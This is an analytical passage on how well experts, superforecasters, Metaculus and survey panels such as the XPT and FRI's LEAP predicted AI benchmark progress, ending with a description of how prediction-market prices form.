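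Steinhardt urged ML researchers to register forecasts for the next year and published his own on 17 July. He explains his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), which began as a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, he estimated the result in several ways and combined the estimates by judgment.

He first estimated the chance of no significant progress. Six papers on record-setting language models had appeared since the beginning of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for papers specifically on mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of neither, but a slow year for one kind of paper is probably a slow year for the other, and the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH. He settled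 on 12%.

Next he listed ways to improve on Minerva. The model answered each problem many times and took the most common answer, and a better way of choosing among the answers might add 8 points or more. Further training on mathematics might add 5, and a better-trained base model about 4. His median estimate of the total gain, assuming a large lab tried, was 21 points, which would bring the score to 71%.

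He also extrapolated from the trend in MATH scores, which by his count had risen 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate they would reach 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the earlier speed and again got 71%. The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for the forecast, because the trend came from one jump by one model and the 60% was a guess. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, he raised his own to 73%.

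For MMLU he noticed that one could already do better than the published record by combining two existing models. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, compared with 54.9% for Chinchilla, and these made up 19 of the 57 subjects. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would add

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

for a total of 74.2%. Hypermind's median for a year later was only 72.5%, and Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low. His own median was 82%.

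### The second year

The table compares the medians with the results on 30 June 2023. The Hypermind medians are the ones Steinhardt saw in July 2022, a month before that round closed. The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
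| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, because it was more bullish and his larger error was on MMLU. But their median forecasts had the same total error across the two benchmarks, 7.8 points.

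These two successes also aren't independent. Steinhardt had moved his MATH forecast toward the Metaculus median and kept his MMLU forecast unchanged because it already agreed with Metaculus. He was also responsible for settling the MATH question if the outcome was ambiguous, a position he called "perhaps a bit sketchy", although there seems to have been little to dispute.

Steinhardt thought the Hypermind crowd did better than either of them on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. The crowd did badly on MMLU, where the result was again far outside its distribution. By October 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%, so the crowd's median was out of date within three months.

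A participant wondered whether some of the Hypermind forecasts were left over from the previous year. Most of the MATH forecasts can't have been, because the median could hardly have risen from 21% to 64% unless most people had revised their forecasts. Old forecasts may have mattered more for MMLU, but there is no breakdown by date to check this. The same participant recalled that the site displayed the current record next to the question, which may have kept uninformed forecasters' predictions close to that record. He did not enter a forecast for MMLU himself because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

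Steinhardt's reasons held up fairly well too. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper, set the new MATH record using a version of GPT-4 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for this kind of problem. Steinhardt attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, and about 8 to fine-tuning on worked solutions the model had generated. He subtracted one point because the model had received less mathematical fine-tuning than Minerva. He had listed most of these factors in advance, but he forgot that new models usually train on more data and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects. The breakdown is his own estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

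His 41st percentile also depended on a rule about training data. The same paper described a better way to choose among many answers, the improvement at the top of his list, which added about 10 points. It didn't count because its training had used data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been close to 80%, at about his 68th percentile. He would still have looked well calibrated, but his forecasts would have been slightly too low on both benchmarks.

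Both 2023 records came from GPT-4, so the second year is close to a single observation. If OpenAI had held the model back until July, both scores would have been lower. The MATH record might have stayed near 50%, below Steinhardt's 10th percentile of 55%. He acknowledged that two questions were very few. The larger set of AI questions that Prieto (2023) analysed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* is a better test of Metaculus.

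### Ranking forecasts that had not resolved

Steinhardt also wanted to include the participants in the XPT, which had run during 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who came from AI and several other fields. The participants had forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not yet score their forecasts in the summer of 2023.

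He used Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the actual 2024 scores because the forecasters had an extra year of information and had just done well. On 2 August 2023, their medians for June 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, higher than those of either XPT group. He then used the full Metaculus distribution to estimate the chance that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile.

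| XPT group | Chance on MATH | Chance on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

There should be only a 5% chance of exceeding a forecaster's 95th percentile. The higher figures suggest that both groups underestimated the chance of fast progress, the superforecasters more so. Steinhardt's own 2024 forecast for MATH had almost the same median as the experts', but his 95th percentile was 97.5% rather than 95%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of exceeding it. He attributed the difference to practice, since people new to forecasting tend to make their intervals too narrow.

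This method is weaker than scoring forecasts against outcomes, even if Metaculus was exactly right. A 5% chance that was correct in 2022 would still move up or down with news. It could, for example, rise to 50% one time in ten and fall to zero the other nine. By the same reasoning, it could reach 15% up to a third of the time. GPT-4's release in between was the kind of news that raises such chances. The figure for the experts on MATH is therefore hardly any evidence against them, and even the superforecasters' 50% on MMLU isn't conclusive.

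The final ranking put Metaculus and Steinhardt roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and then the Hypermind crowd. Hypermind came last mostly because of one bad miss, and the forecasts of the two XPT groups ranked above it hadn't yet resolved. FRI's later findings on the benchmark questions do support ranking the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters.

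### Why the experts looked better in 2023

In 2022 Steinhardt argued that the median ML researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. He had no registered forecasts to prove it, and Ajeya and Piper later looked for other researchers' advance predictions and found none. His evidence was mainly his own expectations in 2021. The crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had astonished him, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had also told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

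In 2023 Steinhardt concluded that experts who registered forecasts had done quite well, and better than the generalists. This is compatible with his 2022 view, because researchers who volunteer for a tournament may be good forecasters even if the typical researcher is a poor one. He thought this selection might explain some of the difference, and guessed that effort explained some too. The expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas in 2023 he was looking at numerical forecasts by people with at least a small financial reason to be right.

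His improvement is evidence for effort over selection, since he was the same person in both years. In 2021 he reacted to other people's numbers, and in 2022 he spent an hour with his group working out his own. But by then he had also seen Minerva, and had told himself to adjust upward because he had been too low before. Samotsvety's forecasters were paid and put in plenty of effort before Minerva, yet still expected far too little progress, which suggests that much of his improvement came from the news about Minerva.

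However, the Hypermind forecasters could also read about Minerva, and their MMLU median still ended up below what two published models could achieve together. Many XPT superforecasters seem to have missed the paper at first. Their initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score, and they raised it only in a later stage of the tournament. The experts' initial forecasts were higher, perhaps simply because they had heard about the result in time. If so, part of their advantage came from following the field closely enough to notice an important paper within weeks.

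The AI Impacts survey of mid-2022 is a useful comparison because its respondents were experts who had not entered a forecasting tournament and had no money at stake. Cotra and Piper point out that these experts expected milestones such as a good high-school history essay to take years, when GPT-4 was only months away. Two differences from the contest could equally explain the experts' long timelines: they had not chosen to compete at forecasting, and they had less reason to put effort into their answers. To separate these explanations, someone would have to pay a random sample of ML researchers to spend an hour on the same questions, then compare their forecasts with those of the contest's volunteers.

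Even the forecasters who did best in 2023 seem to have underestimated progress over the longer term. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for MATH in June 2025 was 88%. The parallel question was still unresolved in October 2025, but another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. The rules of the two questions may differ slightly, but if the scores are comparable, the best system was already about 7 percentage points above the June forecast six months early.

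## Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament

Unlike the Hypermind contest, the XPT put the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters in the strict sense. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on risks such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reversed those figures when it announced the first accuracy results, but the difference hardly matters for what follows.

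The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that draws on its forecasts, describes the main steps. Participants first answered alone. FRI then sorted them into separate online groups of superforecasters and experts. Later it merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030 and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

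According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions. They mostly didn't agree, which makes the tournament more useful as a test because their differing forecasts can be compared with the outcomes. However, each group had heard the other's arguments before making its final forecasts, so the remaining gap may understate how much they would have disagreed on their own.

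By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts only 59 questions, presumably because many asked about several dates.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### The AI results

The table gives the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a benchmark of reading comprehension on long passages.

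| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. It is hard to tell how bad either set of forecasts was, because FRI's summary describes the percentages as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes" without defining the phrase. For a benchmark, it could mean a score within some range around the actual one, or a score at least that high.

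The "at least" reading fits the other evidence on MATH. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. A 21.4% chance of reaching at least the actual score would put that score in the high eighties, which is plausible because the record was 69.6% in mid-2023 and 94.8% at the start of 2025. This consistency check doesn't rule out the other reading.

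If the figures are probabilities of "at least" the observed result, a calibrated forecaster's would average about 50%, not 100%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was then close to that average, and their figures for MATH and MMLU were further off, but not unusually so.

One can also ask how often a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as these averages. For such a forecaster each of the four figures is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the four are independent, the chance that their sum is below x, for any x up to 1, is

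x⁴ / 24.

The experts' figures sum to 0.985, which gives a chance of about 4%. The superforecasters' sum to 0.389, which gives about 0.1%. At the other extreme, if the four figures always moved together, the chances would be about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere in between, probably nearer the second pair, because large language models drove progress on all four. So the experts may have been reasonably well calibrated but unlucky, which is less plausible for the superforecasters, though still possible.

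If the probabilities refer to a score falling within a narrow range, none of this arithmetic applies, because a 21% chance can then be an excellent forecast. But there is little doubt that the forecasts were too low, since FRI also reports that models scored significantly higher on all three benchmarks than forecasters had anticipated.

The Olympiad figures are less precise than they look. On another XPT question, about the arrival of advanced AI, forecasters entered the years for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If FRI collected the Olympiad forecasts in a similar way, a probability of 2.3% lies outside the range that the typical superforecaster specified and depends on how FRI extended the curve. Superforecasters clearly thought gold by 2025 very unlikely, but it is less clear whether they gave it a 2% or a 4% chance, a difference that would matter under the log score.

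### How the groups could tie overall

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a normal distribution, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. In this comparison, FRI scored experts only on questions within their own fields, so forecasts outside their expertise didn't lower their average.

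Part of the explanation for the tie is simply that the four AI outcomes were a small share of the questions. If every question counts equally and the groups were level on the other 34, the experts would have needed an advantage of 1.7 standard deviations on each of the four to open a gap of 0.18 overall:

0.18 × 38 / 4 = 1.71.

A real and fairly large advantage in AI could therefore disappear in the average.

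Many of the other questions also did little to separate the groups. Several were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and an expert who gave such an event a 3% chance would get almost the same Brier score as a superforecaster who gave it 1%.

Both groups expected far too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

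In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters where progress was fast, as on the MATH benchmark, and less accurate where it was slow, as in carbon capture. The two fields had different experts, so a few optimistic individuals can't explain the pattern. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot of it, in which case the AI experts did better partly because their technology happened to advance quickly.

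A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the groups were equally good. Thirty-eight questions, many of them related, are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side. They were enough to separate both groups from the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which is about the 3rd percentile. So the scores did pick up something besides luck, even though they couldn't tell the two expert groups apart. (They were no help in judging long-run views, since FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.)

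### Why simple rules did so well

Individual superforecasters and domain experts failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that didn't occur.

Such questions favour the no-change rule because its error is just the size of the actual change. A forecaster beats it only by predicting a change in the right direction and less than twice the actual size. If a price falls by 2%, for example, a forecaster who predicts a 5% fall does worse than the rule, despite getting the direction right. In the extreme case of direct air capture, the rule was wrong by at most 0.01 million tonnes, assuming the amount captured hadn't shrunk since 2022. The median superforecaster was wrong by 0.31 million tonnes and the median expert by 0.59 million.

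The same condition favours the forecasters on AI benchmarks. The record on MATH was 50.3% when Minerva appeared in mid-2022, and it rose by 19.3 points over the next year. Since records don't fall, any forecast for 2024 between 50.3% and 88.9% was certain to beat the no-change rule, including the experts' median of 80%. Under the rule, AI would also never win a gold medal at the Olympiad. The rule did well overall because of the other kinds of question, so its success is no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

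The rule's success on improbable events also deserves some suspicion, because a rule that gives zero probability to anything unprecedented will score perfectly until something unprecedented happens. Forecasts about nuclear and biological weapons matter mainly because an unprecedented event is possible. A forecaster who gives such an event a 1% chance will score slightly worse than the rule in every year it doesn't happen, but she may still be giving better advice.

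The trend rule is a more serious competitor, because it does expect AI to improve. Even the combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it.

### What the median added

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile in a normal distribution. This gain was more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups, so combining many people's forecasts mattered far more than which group they came from. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule.

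The gain comes from errors that cancel, which happens only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score of 40%, 60% and 90%, and the result is 70%. Their errors are 30, 10 and 20 points, an average of 20, while the median forecast of 60% is only 10 points off. If they had forecast 30%, 40% and 50%, all too low, their errors would average 30 points and the median would also be off by 30.

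Forecasters seem to have made similar errors on the AI questions. Combining their forecasts probably removed a lot of individual noise from the MATH and MMLU predictions, but it couldn't remove a shared expectation that progress would be slow. The median forecast of thirty careful people is unlikely to be eccentric, but all thirty forecasts may still be too low.

### Whether the experts knew AI better

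The AI results support Steinhardt's early ranking of the experts above the superforecasters, but they are weaker evidence that the experts did better because they knew the subject.

Few of the experts were AI specialists. FRI recruited them for several risks, and participants chose which questions to answer. Hadshar reports that five AI experts estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and nine estimated the arrival date of advanced AI. Between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered each of these longer-range questions. The numbers may have been higher for the four resolved outcomes, but these figures suggest that the "domain expert" forecast on an AI question can come from a handful of people.

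The median of five people's forecasts is not very stable, so it needs to be treated with caution. If the five are a random draw from a larger population of AI experts, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them are on the same side of that population's median. In the XPT, FRI asked for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median was 25% among the five AI experts who answered during the tournament, but 5% among the 23 who answered the same question in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% with 34 people and 3% with 78. The survey had no prizes and no group discussion, so sample size may not fully explain the drop in the experts' median.

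The groups may also have differed in what they had read, since many superforecasters seem to have missed Minerva at first. This can't explain the whole gap in the final forecasts, made around October, because participants were discussing Minerva by then. Steinhardt quotes a rationale from the tournament that cites Minerva's result and his own contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters' final MATH forecasts were still lower than the experts'.

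Neither group had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the forecasts closed. The Hypermind participant who had learned GPT-4's MMLU score early also took part in the XPT. He skipped the MMLU question there too, so the tournament's MMLU forecast did not reflect what he knew.

The teams' written arguments suggest that some forecasters knew they were more likely to underestimate AI progress than to overestimate it. Hadshar quotes one team as writing that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Another noted that machine learning had been reaching milestones sooner than expected. On the other side, forecasters pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. These arguments come from the questions about AGI, and that long history is more relevant to AGI than to next year's benchmark scores. A forecaster who applied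 the same scepticism to the MATH benchmark would have predicted too low a score.

The forecasts of training costs fit poorly with the idea that experts simply knew better. Ajeya and Piper report that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Ajeya and Piper expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. In a comment on their article, Lukas Finnveden points out that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. He thought the experts' forecasts were too low at first and much worse afterwards.

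Some participants gave plausible arguments for low forecasts. They said that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting costs, that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the growth of models, and that a shortage of data might keep models small. Experts who understood well where the field was going should have been able to resist these arguments, but it seems that many couldn't. Another commenter saw the episode as a sign of groupthink among superforecasters. However, the experts changed their forecasts most, so deference to people with a reputation for accuracy seems at least as likely an explanation.

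If AI knowledge explains the gap between experts and superforecasters, specialists in pandemics or nuclear weapons should have answered AI questions more like superforecasters did. They apparently did not when forecasting the date of advanced AI. Hadshar gives a median of 2046 both for the nine AI experts and for all 23 or 24 experts together, compared with 2060 for superforecasters. The knowledge explanation fits much better with the forecasts of whether Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030, where the median was 9% for AI experts, 3% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters. The samples are too small to settle whether knowledge explains the gap, and neither forecasting question has resolved.

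Even with larger samples, four AI outcomes wouldn't be enough to rank the groups with much confidence. If the groups were equally skilled and the results independent, the experts would have a 1 in 16 chance of being more accurate on all four by luck. But the results weren't independent, and the experts had predicted more progress on all four, so that chance is closer to 1 in 2.

The choice of outcomes may also exaggerate the gap. The 38 questions included other indicators of AI progress, but FRI highlighted these four in its summary because the results were surprising, and a more optimistic group looks best when progress is surprisingly fast.

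The experts would have shown their knowledge more convincingly if they had predicted less progress than the superforecasters on an AI question and been right. General optimism about AI can't explain such a result, but knowledge of the field can, since someone who understands it should sometimes know that a popular expectation is too high. FRI's summary reports no such case.

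## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

Some of the XPT's questions about AI had answers from only a handful of AI specialists. LEAP, which FRI started three years later, is large enough to avoid that problem. It launched with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and FRI intends to keep surveying them for at least three years.

### How the surveys work

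Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, usually on one theme, such as robotics or AI in science. Not everyone answers every wave. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to the August and September 2025 survey.

Murphy and colleagues recruited the public sample mostly from people who had put a lot of effort into FRI's earlier studies. They reweighted the answers to match the US population on age, education, party and other characteristics, but the participants are probably still more engaged than the average American.

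One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. The 18% figure alone doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Across all such questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Many individual experts may therefore be right even when the median expert is wrong.

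### A vote share mistaken for a probability

FRI misreported the meaning of one of the best-known results from the first wave. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI would write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The first version of the white paper by Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

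*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that FRI asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she thinks rapid progress is impossible.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let p be an expert's probability that progress will really be rapid. Let a be the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it anyway if it isn't. Her expected vote share is then

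S = pa + (1 − p)b.

If she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, then a = 1 and b = 0, so S equals p. FRI's original wording is right for every value of p only in this case. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, an answer of 23% implies that p is about 4%. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.05, the same answer implies that p is about 33%. FRI didn't ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the answers.

The blogger titotal explained the error in full and discussed it with FRI's team, who corrected the wording in November 2025. In the revised text, 23% is the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Some older articles still wrongly call it a probability.

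*A major flaw* also objects that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, describing AGI or something close to it. If so, sceptics had no suitable option. FRI, however, says the scenario describes AI as a useful assistant without transformative effects. This disagreement is harder to settle, but it is another reason not to rely on the result.

FRI worded a later question better, asking for an actual probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The forecast from this question produced the median expert's AGI date of 2050.

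### The first outcomes

As of October 2026, FRI does not seem to have published an accuracy report for LEAP or a count of resolved questions. LEAP's eight waves of five or six questions each make roughly 40 to 48 questions, many with several dates. The earliest dates were at the end of 2025, and many others fall at the end of 2026 or later, so only a small share can have resolved.

The most useful check so far is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Todd, a panellist, compares his own forecasts and the panel's with what has happened since. The table combines his figures with FRI's.

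| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |

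The forecasters probably do tend to expect too little progress, but the table exaggerates this bias. Only the work question has reached its deadline. The others are about records or fast-growing revenue, where a forecast can be proved too low before the deadline but can't be proved too high until then. Any check made before the deadlines will therefore find mostly underestimates.

The panel's forecast on the work question was also better than it looks. FRI told panellists that the share had been 2%, based on an early version of an economics paper, and they expected it to double. A later version gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. If that figure is comparable with the 5.7% figure, the share rose by about 39%. In that case, panellists overestimated growth, and their forecast was too low because the 2% starting figure was too low.

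FrontierMath is stronger evidence of a real bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. Todd had forecast 32%, which he says was higher than most of the panel. (He says the forecast was for the end of 2026, but the question asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. It was too low in either case.) Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, AI passed 90% about four years before then. The question's rules require a score on the original problems, so the official answer may differ somewhat.

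### Five problems out of fifteen

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the survey wave of November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, so AI had reached the 2030 forecast within weeks. FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

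A commenter on FRI's post pointed out how few problems this involved. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15, only two more than the three that the previous top four models had solved between them. Each of those models had solved just one.

With only 15 problems, luck affects scores a good deal. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more, for a score of at least 33%, about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 39%. GPT-5.2's score is therefore fairly weak evidence of how much the models had improved.

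However, the question was about the highest score, so a lucky record still counts, and forecasters should have allowed for the chance of one when many models take a short test. The problems change each quarter, and a later set could be harder, but FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless. Todd gives a higher record of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, but both are far above 14%.

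### METR's time horizon

METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

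These numbers are easier to judge as growth rates. There are 255 days, or 8.4 months, between 20 April and 31 December. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings,

and 8.4 months divided by 1.18 is 7.1 months per doubling. The table does the same for the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
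| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Todd | 6 hours | 4.2 months |
| Four-month doubling | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

Seven months is close to the average doubling time since 2019, but since 2024 the doubling time had been roughly four months. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two trends. By the end of the year, he had stopped forecasting this way. The median panellist in April 2026 still seems to have expected roughly the older pace.

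On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was above the public's forecast for December and only about 10% below the experts'. METR had evaluated the model in March, so the result does not show a doubling in 18 days. The 1.5-hour baseline was out of date when panellists saw it, and most of them probably answered before the new result appeared. Part of their error came from not allowing for models that METR had tested but whose results it had not yet published.

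In June, METR published figures for another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that they were not robust. The Mythos result therefore seems to be the latest that deserves much confidence. In October, Todd still considered his six-hour forecast on track.

Respondents in the same wave also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of that year and kept doubling every 7.1 months, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. To take until the end of 2030, it would have to double about every 39 months. The two medians may come from different people, but experts as a group seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, though the recent data showed little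 sign of one.

### When AI would match the superforecasters

In the fifth wave, panellists forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment Inc objected to that description. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that many of those who gave early dates also argued the milestone wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. New systems also take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck.

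Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone. But its objection is fair in that "bullish" is a misleading word for someone who expects AI to win a test soon because she thinks the test is flawed. The objection doesn't change the forecast dates, and even 2028 may be too late. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. Parity here means that the difference was not statistically significant, which is a lower bar than beating the superforecasters' score.

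### Where the groups differ

Superforecasters and experts mostly gave similar forecasts. In the first three waves, FRI found no statistically significant difference on 69% of the forecasts where it could say which answer meant more progress. Superforecasters predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%. With only about 60 superforecasters, a test will miss modest differences, so the groups may differ on more forecasts than FRI found.

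Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely on some questions. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The public usually expected less progress than either group.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts did better. LEAP's published medians support this less clearly than the XPT's did. Superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on METR's time horizon, but the groups' medians were only six minutes apart, so the outcome will hardly help to rank them. Superforecasters also gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and ForecastBench.

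Superforecasters may also be moving toward the experts' view. FRI asked panellists in the first and eighth waves to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies have changed society. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap in about nine months.

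## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Surveys like LEAP produce new forecasts every few weeks or months. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms update theirs whenever someone trades or revises a forecast, so they can reflect news of a new model within hours. They have also resolved far more questions than any survey panel. But most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, and the most detailed studies of AI forecasts cover a single platform, Metaculus.

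### How a market price forms

Kalshi and Polymarket are large real-money prediction markets. According to Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026), they are exchanges that match people betting "yes" on a question with people betting "no". Suppose the question is whether a company will release a certain model by the end of the month. One trader offers 30 cents for a "yes" contract and another offers 70 cents for a "no". Their offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange can match them, hold the dollar, and pay it to whoever is right. The price of "yes" is then 30 cents.

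The order book is the list of offers that haven't been matched. Suppose it contains offers to sell 100 "yes" contracts at 31 cents, 100 at 34 cents and 100 at 40 cents. A trader who thinks the release has a 50% chance can buy all 300 for $105, and the price rises to 40 cents. With 10,000 contracts at each price, the same rise would cost her $10,500. How much her opinion affects the price therefore depends on how much money other people have put into the market.

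A small bet can shift the odds a lot in a market with few traders. Times of Israel's *As polls show deadlock, betting markets strongly favor Eisenkot to replace Netanyahu* describes two new Polymarket accounts that bet $3,200 on a minor politician becoming Israel's prime minister. The bets briefly put him ahead of an established party leader in the market's ranking. An AI contract with equally little trading would be just as easy to move.

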